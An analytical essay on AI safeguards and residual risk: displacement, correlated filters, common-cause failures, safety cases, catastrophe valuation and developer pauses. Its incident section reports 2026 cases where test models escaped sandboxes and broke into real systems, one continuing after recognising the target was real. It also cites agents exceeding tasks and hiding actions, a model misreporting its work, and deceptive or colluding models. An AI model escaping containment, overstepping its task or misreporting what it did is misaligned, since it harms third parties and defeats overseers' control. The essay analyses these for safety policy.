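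In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) argues against leaving such decisions to a few executives, because public safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge or whom they choose to brief. She doesn't think a review by intelligence officials and technology companies would be any better. She would prefer a network of independent research institutes with their own computers and stable funding, which could examine privacy and false information as well as national security.

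Her objection is especially strong for researchers who want to check a developer's claims. Hatheway notes that organisations without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access to its models or training data. A developer that chooses its own critics can exclude the ones most likely to embarrass it. An outside body should therefore decide which of these researchers get access, though the developer could still require reasonable security.

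A company probably has to make most of the decisions about ordinary customers, because it knows the model and can act quickly. It could still publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses someone and let them appeal to people outside its sales department. A government could reserve some places for hospitals, universities and small companies, and share its knowledge of foreign threats, without choosing every user itself.

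The developer should also review the restriction when a similar open-weight model appears. Attackers can then use the open-weight model without vetting, while the restriction may still keep legitimate users from a better defensive tool.

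## How much risk remains when coverage is partial?

When a developer shuts an attacker out of its model, the attacker may turn to an open-weight model or another company's service. Some of the harm that the safeguard blocked then happens through those systems, so the formula for residual risk has to include it.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

Let displacement, d, be the share of the prevented harm that reappears outside the measure's scope. The formula becomes:

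residual risk = baseline risk × [1 − coverage × effectiveness × (1 − d)]

A safeguard with 70% coverage and 90% effectiveness removes 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the risk and leaves 37%, if none of the prevented harm reappears elsewhere. If a third of it does reappear, the safeguard removes only 0.7 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 42% of the risk and leaves 58%. On a baseline of $10 million a year, this raises the remaining risk from $3.7 million to $5.8 million.

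Displacement (d) measures the harm that shifts elsewhere rather than the number of attackers who switch. If half of the blocked attackers switch to a weaker model and do a third as much damage with it, d is one-sixth and about 48% of the risk remains. If they switch to something more destructive, d can exceed 1, in which case the safeguard increases the total risk.

A developer that looks only at its own service can't see displacement. In the first example, it would measure a 63% fall in risk, while risk to society as a whole fell by 42%. Estimating d requires finding out what blocked users did next, which usually takes information from other companies or the police.

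In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures. They found displacement in 26% of their observations, while in 27% crime also fell outside the target area. Where crime did move, the increase was usually smaller than the original reduction. Terrorists seem to adapt more. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. An AI developer should therefore probably expect little displacement from bored teenagers and a lot from a hacking group with government support.

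### When people take more risks because they feel safer

People may also use a system more, or less carefully, because it seems safe. Let g be the factor by which this multiplies the risk:

residual risk = baseline risk × g × [1 − coverage × effectiveness × (1 − d)]

In the example with displacement, a g of 1.5 would leave 87% of the original risk. If g exceeds about 1.7 (1 divided by 0.58), total risk is higher than before the safeguard. Without displacement, this happens only if g exceeds 2.7. Extra use also has benefits, so a higher total risk may still be acceptable. For example, a hospital that uses an AI assistant for twice as many patients may see more errors and still help more people.

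In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic claim that such responses can cancel out a safety measure. He studied American rules requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, so a g of 1.2 would be enough to cancel the benefit. Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

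Most later evidence is against an offset that large. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on how many people wore seat belts in each American state. If belts made drivers careless, deaths should have risen among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this, and found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had assumed. The evidence of a response is better for racing drivers. In 2007 Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racing drivers can win money by taking risks, so they have a stronger incentive than most commuters, who gain only a few minutes.

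Flood levees may cause a larger response because they affect where people build. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood protection encouraged development on land that could still flood. Suppose a levee stops 90% of floods but the value of the property behind it triples. Expected damage falls to 30% of its original level, but each flood that gets past the levee does three times as much damage. Raymond Burby noted in a 2006 study of New Orleans that the planners of the city's levees expected most of the benefits to come from new development, much of which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. But it is hard to tell how much development levees cause, since governments also tend to build them where they expect growth.

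These cases suggest that people's responses to a safety measure usually reduce its benefit without eliminating it, but can grow over decades as people come to depend on the protection. A company that connects an AI agent to its payment system because the agent's filters seem reliable is like a family that builds behind a levee. If the filters fail, the company has more to lose than before it trusted them. There is reason to expect a larger response from AI users than from drivers, because drivers bear much of the risk of their own carelessness, while a careless AI user may mainly put other people at risk.

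### Additive and weakest-link risks

Suppose ten routes lead to some kind of harm, each causing $1 million of damage a year. If the risk is additive, closing nine leaves $1 million a year. Bad medical advice from ten separate chatbots is roughly additive, because fixing one chatbot helps its users whatever the others do.

With a weakest-link risk, an attacker needs only one open route. Someone trying to steal a model's parameters, for instance, needs only one poorly protected copy. If all ten routes are equally useful and the attacker can easily switch between them, closing nine leaves the full $10 million of damage, and closing the tenth removes all of it. In the formula, d is 1 until the last route closes.

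A risk is weakest-link when somebody, or something, is searching for the gap in protection. A small chance of disaster in many places is not enough. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%, and making nine of them perfectly safe reduces it to 1%. Britain's TPWS could not stop the fastest trains in time, but it still protected slower ones because nobody was searching for its gaps.

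Most attackers can't use every route. Suppose there are ten routes to a certain kind of harm, and 100 groups want to cause it, but 70 of them can manage only the three easiest routes. Closing those three stops 70 groups, even though seven routes remain open. But if the other 30 groups would do 90% of the harm, closing the three routes prevents only 10% of it. A partial measure is therefore worth more when it stops the most dangerous attackers.

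### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works best if they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same requests.

Most pairs of filters lie somewhere between these extremes. If both miss a share q of harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share they miss together is:

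joint misses = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

| Correlation between the misses | Share of harmful requests that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of models. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for pairs of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. AI filters may also err together less often than AI forecasters do. Even so, a developer that adds a second AI filter shouldn't assume the 1% in the top row.

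*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The main reason didn't seem to be that the remaining mistakes were on harder questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were also more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company that uses one of its models to check another may therefore get less protection than it would expect from each model's accuracy.

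The same problem affects the evidence that a safeguard works. Developers often ask several AI models to judge an answer and trust the result if most agree. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), one system looked significantly better than another when the researchers counted each vote as separate evidence, but not when they allowed for judges making the same mistakes.

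Safeguards of different kinds are more promising. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a human researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 6% of the hazards (20% of 30%). The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the assistant spots everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it spots only hazards she also spots. A laboratory can't tell from the assistant's 70% score where in this range the true figure falls.

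Engineers also look for a common cause, a single event that disables several layers at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even an unlikely common cause can dominate the risk. Suppose that two barriers each fail 1% of the time, so that both fail 0.01% of the time if they are independent. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a power cut disables both, the total chance of failure is:

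0.5% + (99.5% × 0.01%) = 0.51%

That is about fifty times higher. Making one barrier ten times as reliable would barely change the total, but giving each barrier its own power supply could remove most of the risk.

Diagrams of layered defences often show each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises this model for treating failures as random when they depend on how the whole system is built. It favours designs that remove the hazard. For example, an AI agent with no access to a payment system doesn't need a filter to stop it from making payments.

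### What AI safety techniques have in common

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether methods of making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven methods against seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to pay the method's cost, including any loss of performance;
- AI abilities grow very large or jump suddenly;
- a model learns to deceive its developers early in training;
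- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- a model applies what it learned in safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

| Method | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings of answers | 5 | 0 |
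| Training on another AI model's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Altering a model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| An AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| People split hard tasks into easier ones for AI to learn from | 2 | 0 |

The first three methods need few resources and fit easily into current ways of training models. All five conditions that may defeat training on people's ratings may also defeat the other two methods. Combining all three may still help with everyday mistakes, but it would add little protection if one of these conditions occurred. Debate between models and changes to a model's internal activity complement each other better, because the only failure condition they clearly share is dangerous behaviour in new situations, but nobody has shown that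 debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

The table counts conditions without estimating how likely each one is, so a method with two likely failures could be worse than one with five unlikely ones. Some entries are also doubtful. Dung and Mai mark the method of splitting tasks as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and outside testing. The analysis is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but fairly good evidence that developers should not multiply the failure rates of similar methods as if they were independent.

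### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

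OpenAI had tested the isolation and meant it to cover this situation, so the failure was within that measure's scope. The company had not extended several other measures to the tests. When it later repeated the tests with the settings it uses for ChatGPT customers, it found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 99%. But those settings prevented nothing in July because OpenAI had not applied them to the tests.

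OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and a "significant majority" of the work of internal coding agents, but not these tests. The company says the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, though attacks are easier to recognise in hindsight.

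People also missed warning signs. A team inside OpenAI saw a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant the May incident was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. After 5 July, the security team blocked a known route and rebuilt the affected service. Closing one route did little because the models kept searching, as a human attacker might, and by 8 July they had found other ways to reach the internet.

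The risk was also concentrated in a small part of the tests. 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other during the incident. Removing such tasks, or teaching models to stop when a task seems impossible, might therefore have covered much of the risk while affecting less than a quarter of the tasks. OpenAI is now training models to stop in such cases.

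OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to six runs, which affected three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left the environment open to the internet.

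Here, everyone thought the isolation covered the contractor's machines, but it was missing there rather than broken by an attack. Anthropic had also left out the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, and says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The earliest incident was in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

| Incident | Failure inside a measure's scope | Measures that didn't reach the activity |
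|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Isolation of an internal test environment; response to early warnings | Customer safeguards; monitoring of models' reasoning |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | None, in practice: the contractor's environment was never fully isolated | Isolation from the internet; customer safeguards; live monitoring |

Both companies left safeguards off to test what the models could do without them. Like the power cut in the earlier example, that one decision removed several layers at once, and it left isolation as the main protection. Some layers could have stayed on. A monitor that watches without blocking anything doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do, although a model that knows about the monitor may behave differently. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable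 models at the time, can use tools. The measure is still partial because it doesn't cover less capable models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as a pilot exercise. The report is also first-hand evidence, but it assesses what could go wrong inside the four companies, so its findings can't be classed as failures inside or outside a measure's scope the way a breach can.

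### What a few disclosed incidents can show

The law firm Lowenstein wrote that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. This is a fair reading, because one incident is enough to show that models can get out of a test environment, but estimating how often they do takes many more.

Anthropic's six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but this is not a reliable failure rate. Four of the six involved the same organisation and the same test, so there were three separate events. If such events happen independently at a steady average rate, seeing three is compatible with an average of about 0.6 to 8.8 in a set of tests this size. The next set may also use more capable models or a different contractor, in which case even a precise rate from these tests would be a poor guide.

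Which incidents become public also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Another company with three similar incidents that reviewed a random 1% of its test runs would have a 97% chance of finding none of them. A company with no disclosed incidents may therefore be safer than its rivals or may have looked less carefully.

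METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects a wider set of 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but not how often they occur, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period or how many failures went unrecorded. The failure rate could be very low or high enough to be worrying.

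Comparisons between models need similar caution. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. A newer one suspected this but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. This may be progress, as Anthropic hopes, but the company accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that. The models also faced different situations.

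The incidents are better evidence about scope. Two companies with large safety teams ran powerful models in places their usual protections didn't cover, and neither fully understood the gap until after the harm. Other developers therefore have reason to check their test environments and contractors, whatever the true rate of such incidents.

### How developers describe the remaining risk

Developers publish their conclusions about risk mainly in system cards, which describe a particular model's tests and safeguards, and in broader risk reports. An early risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

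"Very low" has no agreed numerical meaning. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million at the first probability and $10 billion at the second. A range of probabilities would at least let outsiders compare the estimate with the cost of further safeguards. A single precise number would not necessarily be better than "very low", because there are few data to support it.

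Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. During that gap, any calculation that relied on the filters' intended coverage would have understated the risk.

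The reports also give reasons for their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 is organised by threat, and supports its conclusion about sabotage with separate claims about, for example, experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some developers are also trying to calculate residual risk more explicitly. The Frontier Model Forum describes risk models that combine test results for safeguards with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how long they would keep trying. The developer can then vary each input to see which ones affect the result most. This shows where better evidence would be most useful, although it doesn't make the inputs accurate.

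Outsiders can check whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The claim could still be true, but readers had less reason to believe it than the report implied. METR had seen some private material that most outsiders don't get.

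A company's omissions are much harder to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August report somewhat reassuring, on the assumption that the company was not silently omitting the worst. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version of the pilot report because it might help with misuse or reveal commercial secrets. METR saw the full text, and the company asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. This gave readers some protection against selective editing, but they had to trust METR's judgement and trust that what METR received was complete.

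METR had narrower access when it reviewed the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who sees only a report can't discover an incident that the report doesn't mention.

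This changed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools and systems similar to what its own risk assessment staff have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, privileged legal information and some technical details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with the least access still need permission to publish, and only METR had the highest level of access.

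Most outsiders must still rely on documents, which are often incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers use system cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company safety frameworks, the median was 18% and the highest score, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could at least check the company's claims from inside.

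A developer could make its claims easier to judge by listing the activities that each safeguard doesn't cover. Before July, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it monitored most of its internal coding agents, but an outsider would have learned more from a note that its cybersecurity tests ran without the monitors.

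## Does cost-based reasoning hold when the worst outcome is catastrophic?

The formula for residual risk uses expected harm, so a small chance of an enormous loss can count the same as a much smaller loss that is certain. This is a sensible way to plan for recoverable losses, but it is more controversial for irreversible disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

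### The case for acting early and incompletely

A partial measure can reduce harm now, while a complete one may take decades to develop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies adopt rough precautions early and revise them as problems appear, much as they do with software. He accepts that such precautions will often be poorly justified at first. He would prefer critics to ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it ever answers the questions it left open. A company that runs an imperfect monitor for a year learns what the monitor costs and how many false alarms it raises, which helps the company build a better one.

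Some partial measures also cost little if the danger proves small. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, respond to a letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they look for policies that a government is unlikely to regret. A policy should:

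- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

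The danger in question is AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress with little warning. A law requiring companies to report accidents with models they use only internally would meet the five criteria fairly easily, whereas a ban on new data centres would fail at least the first three. Reports cost little compared with training a model, and governments would learn from them even if AI research never became fully automatic.

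The criteria mainly protect against regretting having done too much. A government that spends $1 billion preparing for a danger that never appears has lost little, but if the danger is real and the preparations remove only a tenth of it, the government will wish it had done more. Fist and colleagues partly answer this by treating preparation as a step toward stronger measures. They would define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They think this will be impossible without preparation now.

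### What an average leaves out

Suppose AI causes $100 million of fraud a year and also carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A filter that stops 90% of the fraud removes $90 million of expected harm a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of catastrophe removes $50 million. If the two cost the same and the company can afford only one, a cost-benefit test favours the filter. Total expected harm then falls by 45%, but the chance of catastrophe stays the same. The company can compensate fraud victims and improve its filter, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody alive to compensate victims or improve safeguards.

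Even a measure aimed at the catastrophe may only postpone it. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. Halving the yearly chance reduces this to 39%, which is a large improvement but still not safe. A measure like this is worth much more if people use the extra time to reduce the yearly chance further.

The probabilities are also guesses because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, loss of control has no historical record. If two experts' estimates of the risk differ a thousandfold, the value they put on halving it does too. A company can then use a cost-benefit test to justify almost any decision, depending on which expert it consults.

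AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the opposite case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society and stayed under human control. If AI is similar, drastic measures against superintelligent systems would make things much worse. This is a serious argument against an indefinite halt. However, the essay describes what it considers the median outcome, and someone could accept that forecast and still want protection against the worst few percent of outcomes. For catastrophic risks it recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, which helps against many dangers but would not help if nobody survived.

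Partial safety measures can also weaken the pressure for complete ones. In Britain, a cheaper train protection system made the fuller one look unnecessary. The remaining risk on the railway was small, but nobody knows how much risk remains with AI, so filters and monitors could relieve the pressure on a company while barely reducing the largest danger.

### When harm has no upper limit

American courts have long compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though going without one was common practice, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. The comparison worked because the cargo had a price. In general, a precaution is worthwhile when:

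reduction in probability × harm > cost

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. It is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than $10^21 of harm, which is millions of years of the world's current economic output. That seems a good reason to reject it. But if the harm is treated as infinite, the expected benefit is infinite too, and any safeguard with a finite cost is worthwhile if it reduces the probability at all. The company can never stop adding safeguards, because the remaining expected harm is always infinite. It also can't choose between them, since halving the probability and reducing it by a trillionth have the same infinite benefit.

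Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't consistently favour caution. A better AI model might cause a catastrophe, but it might also help scientists make a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If any chance of preventing such a disaster has infinite value, then building the model and not building it both have infinite benefits, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

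In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) notice part of this problem. They write that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe's severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that the British ALARP rule eases the difficulty, because a company might release the model once further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth.

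But ALARP uses the same comparison with extra weight on safety. If "grossly" means ten times, the company can stop when:

cost > 10 × reduction in probability × harm

If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is large enough to justify skipping a precaution that reduces the risk, so ALARP gives no more of a stopping point than an ordinary cost-benefit test. It would give one if no remaining precaution reduced the risk, but a developer can almost always delay or cancel a release, which would reduce the risk from that release. In practice, risky activities can continue under ALARP because the harm is given a finite value and there is a separate upper limit on how likely a death may be.

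Assigning the catastrophe a finite value restores the stopping point. If we value 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the total is $80 quadrillion, and lowering the chance of losing them all by one in a million is worth $80 billion. Even with the factor of ten, a company could refuse to spend more than $800 billion on that reduction. But people disagree enormously about the value. Someone who also counts a hundred times as many people in future generations would value the same reduction at about $8 trillion, before applying the factor of ten.

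A developer's own losses have a much lower limit. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the same one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth at most $1 million to its owners. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar gap in nuclear power, where American law caps what operators must pay after an accident, but the cap "does not limit the actual risk of harm".

### Limits on how likely a disaster may be

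Another way to set a stopping point is to limit the probability of a disaster and forbid any activity that exceeds the limit, whatever its benefits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people as intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, a disaster that killed 8 billion people could be expected no more than once in 800 billion years. The regulator doesn't extend its rule in this way, and no developer could show that a new technology met such a limit.

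Most proposals for AI refer to unacceptable risk without giving a number. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an agency that could block models posing unacceptable risk, and gave the American aviation regulator as an example (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). That regulator's guidance does give a number, limiting catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to less than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

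*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves others to set the acceptable level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that government, academia and civil society should set it along with companies, because the risks fall on everyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and rely mainly on those thresholds. This is a reasonable compromise while risk estimates are so poor, but the ability thresholds still depend on a guess about how much risk each ability creates.

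### Precaution and the victims of delay

The precautionary principle lets governments act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how European regulators should use it. They first need a scientific evaluation that identifies a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, consistent with similar measures and free of discrimination. Regulators must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measures as evidence improves.

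Applying the principle therefore still involves weighing costs. The communication warns against aiming for zero risk, and accepts that a total ban may be excessive in some cases and the only possible response in others. The principle mainly changes who has to deal with the uncertainty. A regulator can restrict a product before anyone proves it dangerous, and can make the company responsible for producing the missing evidence.

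Caution can lead to deaths too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose better AI would prevent a million deaths a year once available. A six-month delay would then lead to 500,000 more deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people by more than 1 in 16,000.

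The 500,000 deaths are nearly certain in this example while the reduction is a guess, so the condition may be harder to meet than it seems. If developers learned nothing during the six months, those people would die for no benefit. A delay should therefore come with specific safety work. It also doesn't have to affect models already in use, so hospitals could keep using existing AI while developers paused the training of new models.

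### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because nobody can yet make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

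According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's guidelines require someone outside the group that wrote a training run's safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If the company discovers a new weakness that could invalidate a safety case, it must start a plan to pause every affected run.

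Applying safety cases to training answers one criticism of earlier proposals. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI focus on release and argue, in effect, that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not just because they passed test flights. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. The dissenting report and the vetoes offer some protection against this. But all the leaders with a veto work for OpenAI, and the published guidelines don't commit them to a specific level of tolerable risk.

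By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said that frontier training should have no live internet access, a precaution that doesn't depend on estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

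A developer that can't show that its work is safe enough can also choose not to proceed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies, including Anthropic's, all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

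This condition has some logic, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. It also means that outsiders can't tell from a model's test results alone whether Anthropic will stop.

OpenAI has since paused training several times. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. It also cancelled the release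 of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

These decisions show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop before something goes wrong, because the July and September pauses both followed a failure. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of that. The company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training each new model and using it for research on the next model's abilities.

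Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes researchers inside the companies who go further and question whether training more capable models should continue at all until better safety methods exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but this doesn't establish that careful work can make it small enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate" and that its effort to lead encourages others to race.

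### The objection that somebody else will build it

In September Amodei called for companies to slow AI development, not halt it. He proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to employees', setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on safety.

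The usual objection is that a careful company's restraint helps careless ones. Suppose two companies are racing and whichever wins determines the outcome for everyone. The careful one has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one 10%. If the careful company would have won but drops out, the risk doubles. If both slow down and the risk falls to 2%, everyone is safer. But if there is no decisive winner and each company's model adds its own independent risk, the total is 14.5% with both companies and 10% if the careful one drops out. Whether a lone pause helps therefore depends partly on whether the winner has any power to prevent its rivals' disasters.

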